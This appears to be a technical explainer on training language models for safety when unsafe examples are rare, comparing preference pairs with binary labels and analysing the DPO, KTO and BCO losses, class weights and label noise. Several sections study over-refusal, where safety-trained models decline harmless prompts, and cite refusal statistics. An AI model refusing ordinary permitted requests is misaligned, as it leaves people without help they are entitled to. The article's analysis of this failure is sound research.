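# Training alignment from rare unsafe examples: binary labels or preference pairs

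## Two ways to record a judgement, and why unsafe examples are scarce

In alignment training, developers teach a large language model to give useful answers and decline harmful requests. Much of this training consists of judgements on the model's responses, which take one of two forms. A preference pair records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A binary label marks a single response as safe or unsafe, or as desirable or undesirable. Researchers disagree about which form works better when unsafe examples (prompts with responses that break the safety rules in force) make up only a small share of the data.

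The disagreement mixes three choices that developers make: the form of the data, the loss function (the formula that turns the data into changes to the model), and the prompts on which they collect judgements. Each can change independently of the others, so an experiment that changes two at once cannot show which one mattered.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a large pretrained Llama model continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and parts of a calendar.

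In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers gather good responses and train the model to imitate them word by word. This teaches the model to respond like an assistant, but the data include no examples marked as responses to avoid.

Training on judgements fills that gap. In the classical version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

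P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimised too strongly for its scores can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model diverges from it.

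Newer methods train the language model directly, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) uses preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO, 2024) uses binary labels. Both normally still compare the model being trained with the reference model. The form of the data does not determine whether to use a reward model, since one can also learn from binary labels.

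### One prompt, recorded twice

Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without the neighbour knowing, and the model produces two responses. One declines and suggests asking for a guest password. The other gives working instructions for breaking in. An annotator who compares them stores a single record: the prompt, both responses, and a note that the refusal is better. An annotator who judges them one at a time stores two records, the prompt with the refusal (safe) and the prompt with the instructions (unsafe). For these two responses the choice of form hardly matters. It matters when the responses are closer in kind:

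| The two responses | As a preference pair | As binary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful refusal; full instructions | First is better | Safe; unsafe |
| Partial instructions; full instructions | First is better | Unsafe; unsafe |
| Helpful refusal; curt refusal | First is better | Safe; safe |

The middle column never changes. Someone who has only that column cannot tell whether the better response was a good refusal or just a less complete guide to breaking in. The Bradley-Terry formula discards the same information, since scores of 9 and 7 give the same probability, 0.88, as scores of −7 and −9. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

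Binary labels have the opposite defect. In the last row, they do not favour the refusal that helps the user over the one that does not. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies how language models grade responses, notes that a grader who sees one response at a time can miss subtle differences. But comparison magnifies differences in tone or style that should not count, and a set of comparisons can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) raises a more worrying problem in medicine, where a response can win the vote because it is clear and confident, even though it is less accurate or less safe. Such a pair trains the model to favour the worse response. Telling annotators to compare on safety alone should reduce the problem, but the pair then no longer records the general judgement of quality that made it attractive.

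It is less clear how much a model's performance suffers when its training data omits the absolute level. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar gaps between the two scores but different levels. Models trained on pairs whose better response scored 8 or more did 9.35 points better overall than those trained on pairs whose better response scored 6 or less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a weak effect of level, but it tested pairs in which both responses had identical scores, so they contained no real preference to learn. *AIR* is the better guide to ordinary data, but its largest gains were in instruction following and reasoning, which leaves the question open for safety.

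Converting one form into the other does not recover the missing information. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turn pairs into labels by counting every preferred response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. This method labels the partial break-in instructions in the second row of the table as desirable. Turning labels into pairs requires two responses to the same prompt with different labels, so it can't be done with a log that holds only one response per prompt.

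The labelling criterion also matters. If responses are labelled only for safety, needless refusals count as good examples. Refusing to explain how to boil an egg, for instance, is safe but undesirable.

### How pairs became standard

Single judgements are the older form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early systems learned from people's direct ratings of what an agent did, and that two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to Atari games in 2017, and work on language models followed from 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning, which ChatGPT made famous later that year.

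The usual reason for preferring comparisons is the assumption, reported in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), that people find it easier to compare two things than to give an absolute score. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two is better. This is a good argument against a ten-point scale, but a weaker one against a yes-or-no question about a written safety rule.

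Ethayarajh and colleagues argued in 2024 that single labels (approvals and disapprovals) are more plentiful than preferences and cheaper to collect, and that they are enough with a suitable loss function. Many chat products already collect such labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers also call their method, KTO, "the natural choice" for binary feedback, especially when one class far outnumbers the other. Safety data usually have this imbalance.

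### Three kinds of scarcity

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) observes that many safety applications involve finding rare failures among mostly safe examples. One of its training sets, made of computer commands, is 99% safe. As a running example with the same proportion, suppose a developer has 10,000 responses, each to a different prompt and each with a binary label. Of these, 9,900 are labelled safe and 100 unsafe.

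If every example counts equally, the unsafe ones make up 1% of the terms in the loss. A class weight, which multiplies the loss on every example of one class, could correct this. A factor of 99 on the unsafe examples would give the two classes equal total weight. Whether that is the right fix depends on why there are only 100 unsafe examples, which the count alone doesn't show. The model might have failed on 2% of 5,000 harmful prompts, or on half of 200. Or the 100 might all be rewordings of one recently discovered trick.

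With 5,000 harmful prompts and 100 failures, the model is mostly safe and seldom produces a response to label unsafe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Collecting such failures is slow. At a rate of one failure in 10,000 tries, 100 unsafe responses take about a million generations. A class weight helps by making the few collected failures count for more, but it cannot supply kinds of failure that nobody has sampled. New pairs are easy to make, since each unsafe response needs a safe response to the same prompt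 and a mostly safe model produces one almost immediately. New prompts help to the extent that they provoke failures more often.

With only 200 harmful prompts, the shortage is of harmful user requests. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from five chatbot platforms, contains toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations and toxic model responses in 3.0% to 5.8%, depending on the detector. These figures are at best a rough guide to how common harmful content is, because one of the detectors scores rudeness, threats and insults, and could miss a polite request for help with fraud.

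Giving the unsafe class more weight leaves much of this problem unsolved. The model responded safely to 100 of the 200 harmful prompts, and those responses are labelled desirable along with 9,800 ordinary answers, so the extra weight doesn't apply to them. A second response to one of the same 200 prompts allows a comparison but doesn't extend the data to new harmful requests. The remedy is to collect more harmful prompts, of more kinds, whether the judgements are recorded as binary labels or preference pairs.

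A newly discovered trick is the hardest case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They forecast such failures from smaller tests so that developers can patch them early. When a trick is first discovered, the developer has only a handful of known cases, probably in similar words. A large class weight makes those cases count for more in training, but the model may learn their wording instead of the fault. A preference pair on a known prompt at least supplies the response the developer wanted, but neither method shows how far the failure extends. To find out, the developer needs new prompts, some that seek the same harm in different words and some that only resemble the harmful ones and should be answered.

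### Two ways to fail

Those harmless look-alikes matter because an aligned model can fail in two ways. It can produce unsafe content in response to a harmful prompt (harmful compliance) or decline a harmless one (over-refusal). The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines. It doesn't fully measure harmful compliance, because a model can respond to a harmful prompt safely without declining, for instance by arguing the user out of the plan. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, because it excludes harmless prompts, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

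Safety training can cause over-refusal. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained on harmful requests followed by refusals comes to associate refusal with everything those requests have in common, including innocent words and phrasings, and then declines harmless prompts that share them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both scored 100% for safety when the harmful request was explicit. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, refusals rose from 1.6% for the original model to 41.2% for one version and 36.4% for the other.

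*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 openly available models, so measuring one does not give the other. On borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied harmfully with 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata-7B did badly on both, with 40.70% over-refusal and 11.70% harmful compliance. The over-refusal figures are more reliable because the two judge models that graded the responses largely agreed on refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

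Anthropic reports both failures separately in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September 2026. Without a system prompt (instructions that a product places before the conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The system prompt therefore removed about nine in ten of the harmful responses but added roughly one needless refusal per 300 harmless requests.

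## What the training losses do with a pair and with a single label

Whether a model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones depends on which responses training makes more likely, and by how much. That in turn depends on the loss function. DPO, KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a second method for binary labels, all change the model through the same quantity, the implicit reward of a response:

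r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The model in training gives that response with probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The logarithm is natural. The developer chooses the constant β, often 0.1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. With β = 1, a reward of 1 means the response is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and a reward of −1 means its probability has fallen by the same factor.

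The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. An unsafe response therefore starts with a reward of 0 whether the reference model gave it nine times in ten or once in a million.

DPO compares this reward with the reward of another response to the same prompt. KTO and BCO may have only one response per prompt, so they compare it with a threshold they compute from other examples.

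### DPO: two responses to one prompt

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For any reward R(x, y), a known formula gives the model that best meets this goal:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to x sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

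The first term is the implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and for two responses to the same prompt the Z(x) terms cancel. Write r₊ for the implicit reward of the better response and r₋ for that of the worse one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

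−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Each DPO training step pushes the log-probability of the better response up and that of the worse one down. The size of each push is the constant β times the gradient factor, σ(r₋ − r₊). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when both rewards are 0, and falls to 0.12 when the better response's reward is higher by 2. If the worse response's reward is much higher, the factor approaches 1, so DPO changes the model most on the pairs it ranks most wrongly.

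### KTO: a threshold from mismatched responses

With a single labelled response there is nothing to cancel Z(x), and the loss needs some other zero point. KTO borrows one from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss affects them less. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept this general shape but replaced the original curve with σ, because the exponent in the original made training numerically unstable. The loss for one example is

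desirable response: λ_D · (1 − σ(r − z))

undesirable response: λ_U · (1 − σ(z − r))

λ_D and λ_U are the class weights, both 1 by default, and z is the reference point. In theory z is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference model. This is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the model itself would write. It is zero while the two models are identical and positive once they differ.

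The reference point z discourages the model from making a desirable refusal more likely by refusing more often in general. That would increase the divergence, so z would rise along with r and the loss would hardly improve. To lower the loss, the model has to raise the probability of that particular refusal without a matching rise elsewhere.

Sampling new responses at every step to measure the divergence would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the examples already in a small batch. It shifts the responses by one place, so that each prompt is paired with the response to a different prompt, such as a question about a neighbour's wifi with a recipe. KTO computes log(π/π_ref) for each mismatched pair, averages the results, and replaces a negative average with 0. If four mismatched pairs give 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.0, the estimate is 0.2 and z is 0.2 times β. Every example in the batch shares this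 z, which training treats as a constant.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because the matched ones are often deliberately clear examples of good or bad, with unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Cutting it off at 0 raises it, and it falls if the model learns to avoid bad responses regardless of the prompt. Small batches also make the estimate noisy, so Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends at least four examples per batch.

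In a dataset that is 1% unsafe, about 96% of random batches of four contain no unsafe example. When a batch does contain one, safe responses to ordinary prompts mostly determine the threshold for that example.

### BCO: a classifier whose loss bounds DPO's

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. They take σ(r) as the predicted probability that a response is good and train with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. This is −log σ(r) for a desirable response and −log σ(−r) for an undesirable one. Their main theorem states that for any two responses to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is larger than the DPO loss:

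−log σ(r₊ − r₋) < −log σ(r₊) − log σ(−r₋)

The proof takes a few lines. Write a for r₊ and b for −r₋. Since σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the loss −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e^(−t)). The right-hand side is therefore the logarithm of

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b))

The left-hand side is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a+b)). The product is larger than 1 + e^(−(a+b)) by e^(−a) + e^(−b), which is always positive, so the product's logarithm is also larger.

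A low cross-entropy therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, but a low DPO loss does not guarantee a low cross-entropy.

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a shift δ from both rewards. The DPO loss stays the same, because δ cancels in the difference, so the bound holds for every δ. The excess becomes e^(−(r₊−δ)) + e^(r₋−δ). The product of these two terms does not depend on δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at δ = (r₊ + r₋)/2, the midpoint between the rewards. Binary data may contain no pairs, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of the desirable examples and that of the undesirable ones. Its full loss is

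average over desirable examples of −log σ(r − δ), plus average over undesirable examples of −log σ(δ − r)

The theorem concerns two responses to the same prompt, whereas this loss averages over each class separately. The sum of the two averages still bounds the average DPO loss if the prompts in both classes come from the same distribution, even if the prompts themselves differ. The guarantee fails if, for example, the unsafe responses respond to questions about weapons and the safe ones to questions about cooking.

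Unequal class sizes can also disturb δ. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on one user's writing against a much larger body of other users' text. They warn that averaging all the rewards in a batch together pulls δ towards the larger class. With 9,900 safe examples at a reward of 1 and 100 unsafe ones at −1, the midpoint of the class averages is 0, but the average over all examples is 0.98. Using 0.98 instead of 0 as the threshold reduces the gradient factor for an unsafe example from 0.27 to 0.12, because the model appears to have already learned from that example. Ma and colleagues instead keep a separate running average for each class and use the midpoint of the two as δ.

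The three losses treat an unsafe response as follows, leaving out the common factor β:

| Loss | What it compares the reward with | Gradient factor for an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reward of the better response to the same prompt | σ(r₋ − r₊) |
| KTO | z, the estimated drift from the reference model | λ_U · σ(r − z) · σ(z − r) |
| BCO | δ, the midpoint between the two class averages | σ(r − δ) |

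### When both responses become less likely

Suppose β = 1 and one harmful prompt has a safe response with a reward of 1 and an unsafe response with a reward of −1. The DPO loss is then 0.127, and the cross-entropy without a shift is 0.627. If the rewards fall to −3 and −5, the difference is still 2, so the DPO loss stays at 0.127, but the cross-entropy rises to 3.06.

The DPO loss for a pair can be the same for very different response probabilities. Suppose the reference model gave the safe response with probability 0.30, the unsafe one with probability 0.10, and something else the rest of the time. Rewards of 1 and −1 change the first two probabilities to 0.82 and 0.04. Rewards of −3 and −5 give the same loss but change them to 0.015 and 0.0007, which leaves 98% of the probability on responses outside the pair, some of which may be unsafe.

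*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both the better and the worse responses dropped after DPO, on both training and test data. It identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the better and worse responses' log-probabilities, the directions of parameter change that raise each one fastest. One small DPO step changes the better response's log-probability in proportion to g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋. The first term is the direct effect of raising the better response's log-probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the worse one's. If the two responses overlap enough, the second term is larger and the better response also becomes less likely.

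*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives a small example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The same mechanism lowered refusal rates when both responses in a safety pair were refusals. Binary labels would have marked both refusals as safe, and the loss would have raised the probability of both.

Splitting the DPO loss into two parts shows where the gap lies. Write u for r₊ − r₋. Because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u,

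−log σ(u) = −u/2 − ½ · [ log σ(u) + log σ(−u) ]

The first part, −u/2, equals −r₊/2 + r₋/2. Minimizing it raises r₊ and lowers r₋. Each term involves only one response, so a program could compute this part from single labelled responses. The second part is the same whichever response the annotator preferred. It is smallest when the rewards are equal and grows as they move apart, so it acts as a regularizer, a term that limits how far training goes. At u = 2 the parts are −1 and 1.127, which add up to the loss of 0.127.

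DPO thus uses the annotator's judgement only as a pointwise signal, which is a reason to think training does not need pairs as such. But the signal is still relative. When annotators compare a response with several alternatives, the response's average signal is the share of comparisons it wins, minus one half. Partial break-in instructions that always beat full ones therefore get a positive signal.

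The regularizer constrains only the gap between the two responses in the pair, so both can become less likely. This could not happen if it constrained the gaps between all possible responses, because the probabilities for a prompt sum to 1 and cannot all fall at once. KTO and BCO instead constrain the level of each reward by comparing it with a threshold.

BCO's threshold, however, can move. In the example with rewards of −3 and −5, the shift is −4 if this is the only prompt. Subtracting it gives rewards of 1 and −1, and the cross-entropy returns to 0.627. BCO therefore does not penalize a fall in reward that affects all the data equally.

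BCO's shift, δ, does not fully offset a drop in rewards that affects only some prompts. Suppose one prompt has rewards of 1 and −1 and another has −3 and −5. The class averages are −1 and −3, so δ, their midpoint, is −2. BCO's loss is then 1.36 on each prompt, while DPO's remains 0.127. If 99 prompts have rewards of 1 and −1 and one harmful prompt has −3 and −5, δ is only −0.04, and BCO's loss on the harmful prompt is 3.02, almost what it would be without a shift. BCO's loss therefore rises when rewards collapse on only a few harmful prompts, provided the data include safe responses to those prompts.

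It is reasonable, up to a point, for a loss not to penalise a uniform fall in implicit reward. Jung and colleagues note that the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model has to fall below 0 as the model changes. They criticise KTO because its z cannot go below 0, which in their view holds the model too close to the reference model. Still, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that removing KTO's reference point altogether lowered scores by about four points on each of two reasoning tests, so even the clipped estimate of z is better than a constant 0.

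### Severe failures and wrong labels

The KTO and cross-entropy losses differ most on the examples that the model gets badly wrong. With the threshold at 0 and a class weight of 1, the gradient factors for an unsafe response are:

| Reward of the unsafe response | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

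At a reward of 3, cross-entropy pushes the unsafe response down 21 times as hard as KTO does. KTO's factor there is 0.045, the same as for an unsafe response with a reward of −3, which training has already made much less likely. KTO also gives a factor of 0.045 to a safe refusal whose reward has fallen to −3. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the KTO update tends to zero as the reward goes to plus or minus infinity.

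Every reward starts at 0, so an unsafe response reaches 3 only if training has made it more likely. With β = 0.1, a response of 300 word pieces reaches 3 once each piece is, on average, only about 10% more likely than before. Dangerous instructions written in a clear, confident style could gain that much from training on thousands of ordinary answers in the same style that are labelled desirable. KTO's factor is highest for an unsafe response that the reference model already gave often and that training has not yet changed. The neglected cases are therefore the ones that training has made more likely, whether or not they were the most common failures before.

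Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that skipping such examples may help. Human feedback is noisy, and a model may fit an example very badly because someone mislabelled it. Skipping that example lets the model learn more from the rest of the data. In one of their experiments, changing KTO's loss from 1 − σ to −log σ, the cross-entropy shape, lowered scores on the two reasoning tests by 9.4 and 11.0 points. But they warn that KTO may also skip examples that are hard but necessary. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equitably, and BCO did better than KTO in their own tests on general preference data. Neither group tested whether the shape of the loss changes how a model handles its worst safety failures.

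Noise is a more serious problem when one class is rare. If annotators mislabel a random 1% of the log's 9,900 safe and 100 unsafe responses, they mark 99 safe responses as unsafe and 99 unsafe ones correctly. Half of the 198 unsafe labels are false, and each false one trains the model away from a good answer. KTO would ignore many of these mislabeled answers once training on similar good answers had raised their rewards. It would also ignore a dangerous response whose reward had risen for the same reason, because the loss can't distinguish the two cases.

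A person can separate them, and 198 responses are few enough to check by hand. After that check, the argument from noise is much weaker, and cross-entropy looks like the better choice for the unsafe class. With thousands of unchecked thumbs-down votes, KTO's more cautious loss is easier to defend.

For developers who stay with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data. For the same change in probability, halving β lowers a reward from 3 to 1.5 and raises the gradient factor from 0.045 to 0.149. But β also multiplies the whole gradient, so the gradient grows by only about two thirds. A class weight does not fix the problem, because it multiplies the gradient by the same factor for new, severe and already suppressed failures.

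Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Another of Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorems concerns a prompt on which a majority, a share p of the judgements, prefers response A and the rest prefer B. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of A against B are

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)

With p = 0.6, β = 1 and a reference model that gives B four times as often as A, DPO's odds of A over B are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the model still gives B more often, although most annotators rejected it. KTO with equal class weights puts all the probability on A. At β = 0.1 the first factor rises to about 58, and DPO fails in this way only if the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1. Two long responses can easily differ that much in probability, so the failure is still possible at the smaller β.

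Following the majority completely helps if A is the refusal. But if 60% of annotators accept a borderline answer and 40% call it unsafe, the 40% have no effect on KTO's minimum. The class weights move the cut-off. When an undesirable label counts nine times as much as a desirable one, KTO raises a response only if more than 90% of its labels are desirable. Cross-entropy's minimum instead changes gradually with the share of desirable labels. With equal weights and 60% approval, its minimum for that response alone is a reward only 0.41 above the threshold.

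### When the prompt gives away the label

In a pair, terms that depend only on the prompt, such as Z(x), cancel. With single labels they don't cancel, and KTO and BCO both replace them with one shared threshold. This causes a problem if unsafe labels occur only on harmful prompts, because the topic then predicts the label and the model can lower its loss by responding to the topic rather than the conduct.

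Suppose every example about breaking into things is labeled unsafe, and every safe example is about something else. Training can then reduce the loss by making all detailed answers about locks and passwords less likely, including good advice on which lock to buy. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. These may be blanket refusals, which would lead to over-refusal.

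The strength of this confound depends on which prompts the safe examples cover. If the log contains 5,000 harmful prompts and 100 failures, 98% of the responses to harmful prompts are labelled safe, and the topic alone predicts little. If it contains 200 harmful prompts and 100 failures, half of those responses are unsafe, compared with none of the responses to ordinary prompts. If a newly discovered trick has worked every time, all the responses to prompts that use it are unsafe.

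Preference pairs remove the effect within each prompt, but they do not determine how the model treats similar prompts. The training data therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble the unsafe ones, whether it uses pairs or binary labels.

The first version of BCO included a correction for mismatched prompts, which Jung and colleagues called underlying distribution matching. It multiplied the loss of each undesirable example by p₊(x)/p₋(x), where p₊(x) is how common the prompt x is among the desirable examples and p₋(x) is how common it is among the undesirable ones. This makes the undesirable examples count as if their prompts came from the desirable set, which restores the condition behind the bound.

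Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* illustrates the intended use with a model that writes well but codes poorly. Its thumbs-up votes come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down votes mostly from coding prompts. Without a correction, the model could learn that code is bad.

To estimate the ratio, Jung and colleagues use a small text-embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then train a simple classifier to predict the prompt's class. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability q of coming from the desirable class, the ratio is q/(1 − q). This formula assumes the two classes are the same size. With 9,900 desirable examples and 100 undesirable ones, it gives a ratio 99 times too high unless the developer balances the classifier's training data.

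The correction is awkward for safety data because it gives the unsafe examples on any kind of prompt the same total weight as the desirable examples on that kind. In the log with 200 harmful prompts, 100 of the 9,900 safe responses are to harmful prompts, while all the unsafe responses are, so the ratio is 1/99. BCO averages each class separately, which gives each of the 100 unsafe examples 99 times the weight of a safe one, and the ratio cancels this extra weight exactly. For the new trick that always works, the desirable set contains no such prompts, so the ratio is 0 and the unsafe examples drop out of training.

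This is an inference from the formula that Jung and colleagues' experiments do not test. Distribution matching improved their models' win rates, but they scored helpfulness on general prompts and did not measure refusals of harmful ones. They also tried the reverse correction, which leaves the undesirable examples alone and multiplies the desirable ones by p₋(x)/p₊(x). It gave the best result against one comparison model and did worse than no matching against another. On safety data, the reverse correction would keep the unsafe examples at full weight but give ordinary answers almost no weight, which could cause over-refusal.

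Jung and colleagues' June 2025 revision leaves the ratio out of the loss. Hugging Face's software still offers it as an option, with default limits of 0.5 and 10 on the estimated ratio, so an unsafe example on an unmatched prompt keeps at least half its weight. A developer can also fix the mismatch by adding safe responses to the data for the prompts on which the model failed.

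## What extra weight on a rare class can do

A developer can also leave the data as they are and raise the class weight on the unsafe examples. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues give a rule for setting the two weights. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, they recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

The total weight of the desirable class should therefore be 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable class. In the running example, n_D is 9,900 and n_U is 100. With λ_D at its default of 1, the ratio is 99/λ_U, so each unsafe example gets a weight between 66 and 99.

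The rule comes from experiments and has no theoretical basis. On unbalanced data drawn from three public preference collections, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, whichever class was rare. On UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-judged preference pairs, 1 to 1 worked best. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that the desirable class should get the larger share because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. They also say that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity. In the running example that means a weight above 99, but they don't say how far above. Their example of a large correction is a weight of 13.33, on data with ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, so a weight of 99 is a long extrapolation from it.

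### The price of a weight of 99

At a weight of 99, half of the training signal comes from 100 examples, and their accidental features (a favourite phrase, an unusual topic) count for a great deal. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, if all the examples are independent and equally variable. With 9,900 common examples at weight 1 and 100 rare examples at weight 99, the weights sum to 19,800 and their squares sum to 9,900 + 100 · 99² = 990,000. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives an effective sample size of 396, down from 10,000.

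| Weight on each unsafe example | Desirable total ÷ undesirable total | Effective sample size | Desirable share of labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5,970 | 90.9% |
| 66 | 1.5 | 611 | 98.5% |
| 99 | 1 | 396 | 99% |
| 198 | 0.5 | 224 | 99.5% |

The last column gives KTO's cut-off for a response on which annotators disagree, λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

The noise also varies from one training step to the next. Ethayarajh and colleagues train on 32 examples per step. At that size, about 72% of random batches from the running example contain no unsafe response. Most of the rest contain exactly one, which has 76% of the batch's total weight. Drawing unsafe examples more often, instead of weighting them, would reduce this variation, but the model would then see each of them about 99 times in one pass through the data and could memorise them.

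Wrong labels are the larger danger. As noted above, a random 1% labelling error rate makes 99 of the 198 unsafe labels false. For these counts, the rule gives a weight between 33 and 49.5. At 49.5, the 99 good answers mislabelled as unsafe have a total weight of about 4,900, against 9,801 for the correctly labelled good answers, so a third of the weight on good answers trains the model away from them. If a developer doubles the weight to 99 to put safety first, the mislabelled answers' total rises to 9,801. The two effects are then equal at the start of training, and the model gets no net encouragement towards whatever ordinary good answers have in common. The same error rate is harmless at a weight of 1, but developers should check the unsafe labels by hand before using a large weight.

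A class weight also applies equally to every example in the class, and it does nothing for kinds of failure missing from the data. If 60 of the 100 unsafe examples are rewordings of one trick and only one example shows another, the first trick gets 60 times the total weight of the second, whatever the class weight is.

The harmful prompts are also unbalanced. In the version of the log with 200 of them, the 100 safe responses keep a weight of 1, so training pushes bad responses down 99 times as hard as it pushes good ones up. Very little in the loss steers the probability taken from bad responses towards a helpful refusal. Raising the weight of those 100 safe responses too would make sense, but it requires a weight for each example or each kind of prompt, and KTO has only one weight per class.

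### KTO's own test of the weights

Ethayarajh and colleagues tried five values of λ_D with λ_U fixed at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraFeedback, split into equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. The second column of the table below gives the unsafe weight that would produce the same balance in the running example. BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, GSM8K school mathematics, MMLU knowledge and HumanEval programming.

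| λ_D | Equivalent unsafe weight | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 198 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 132 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 99 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 74 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 50 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

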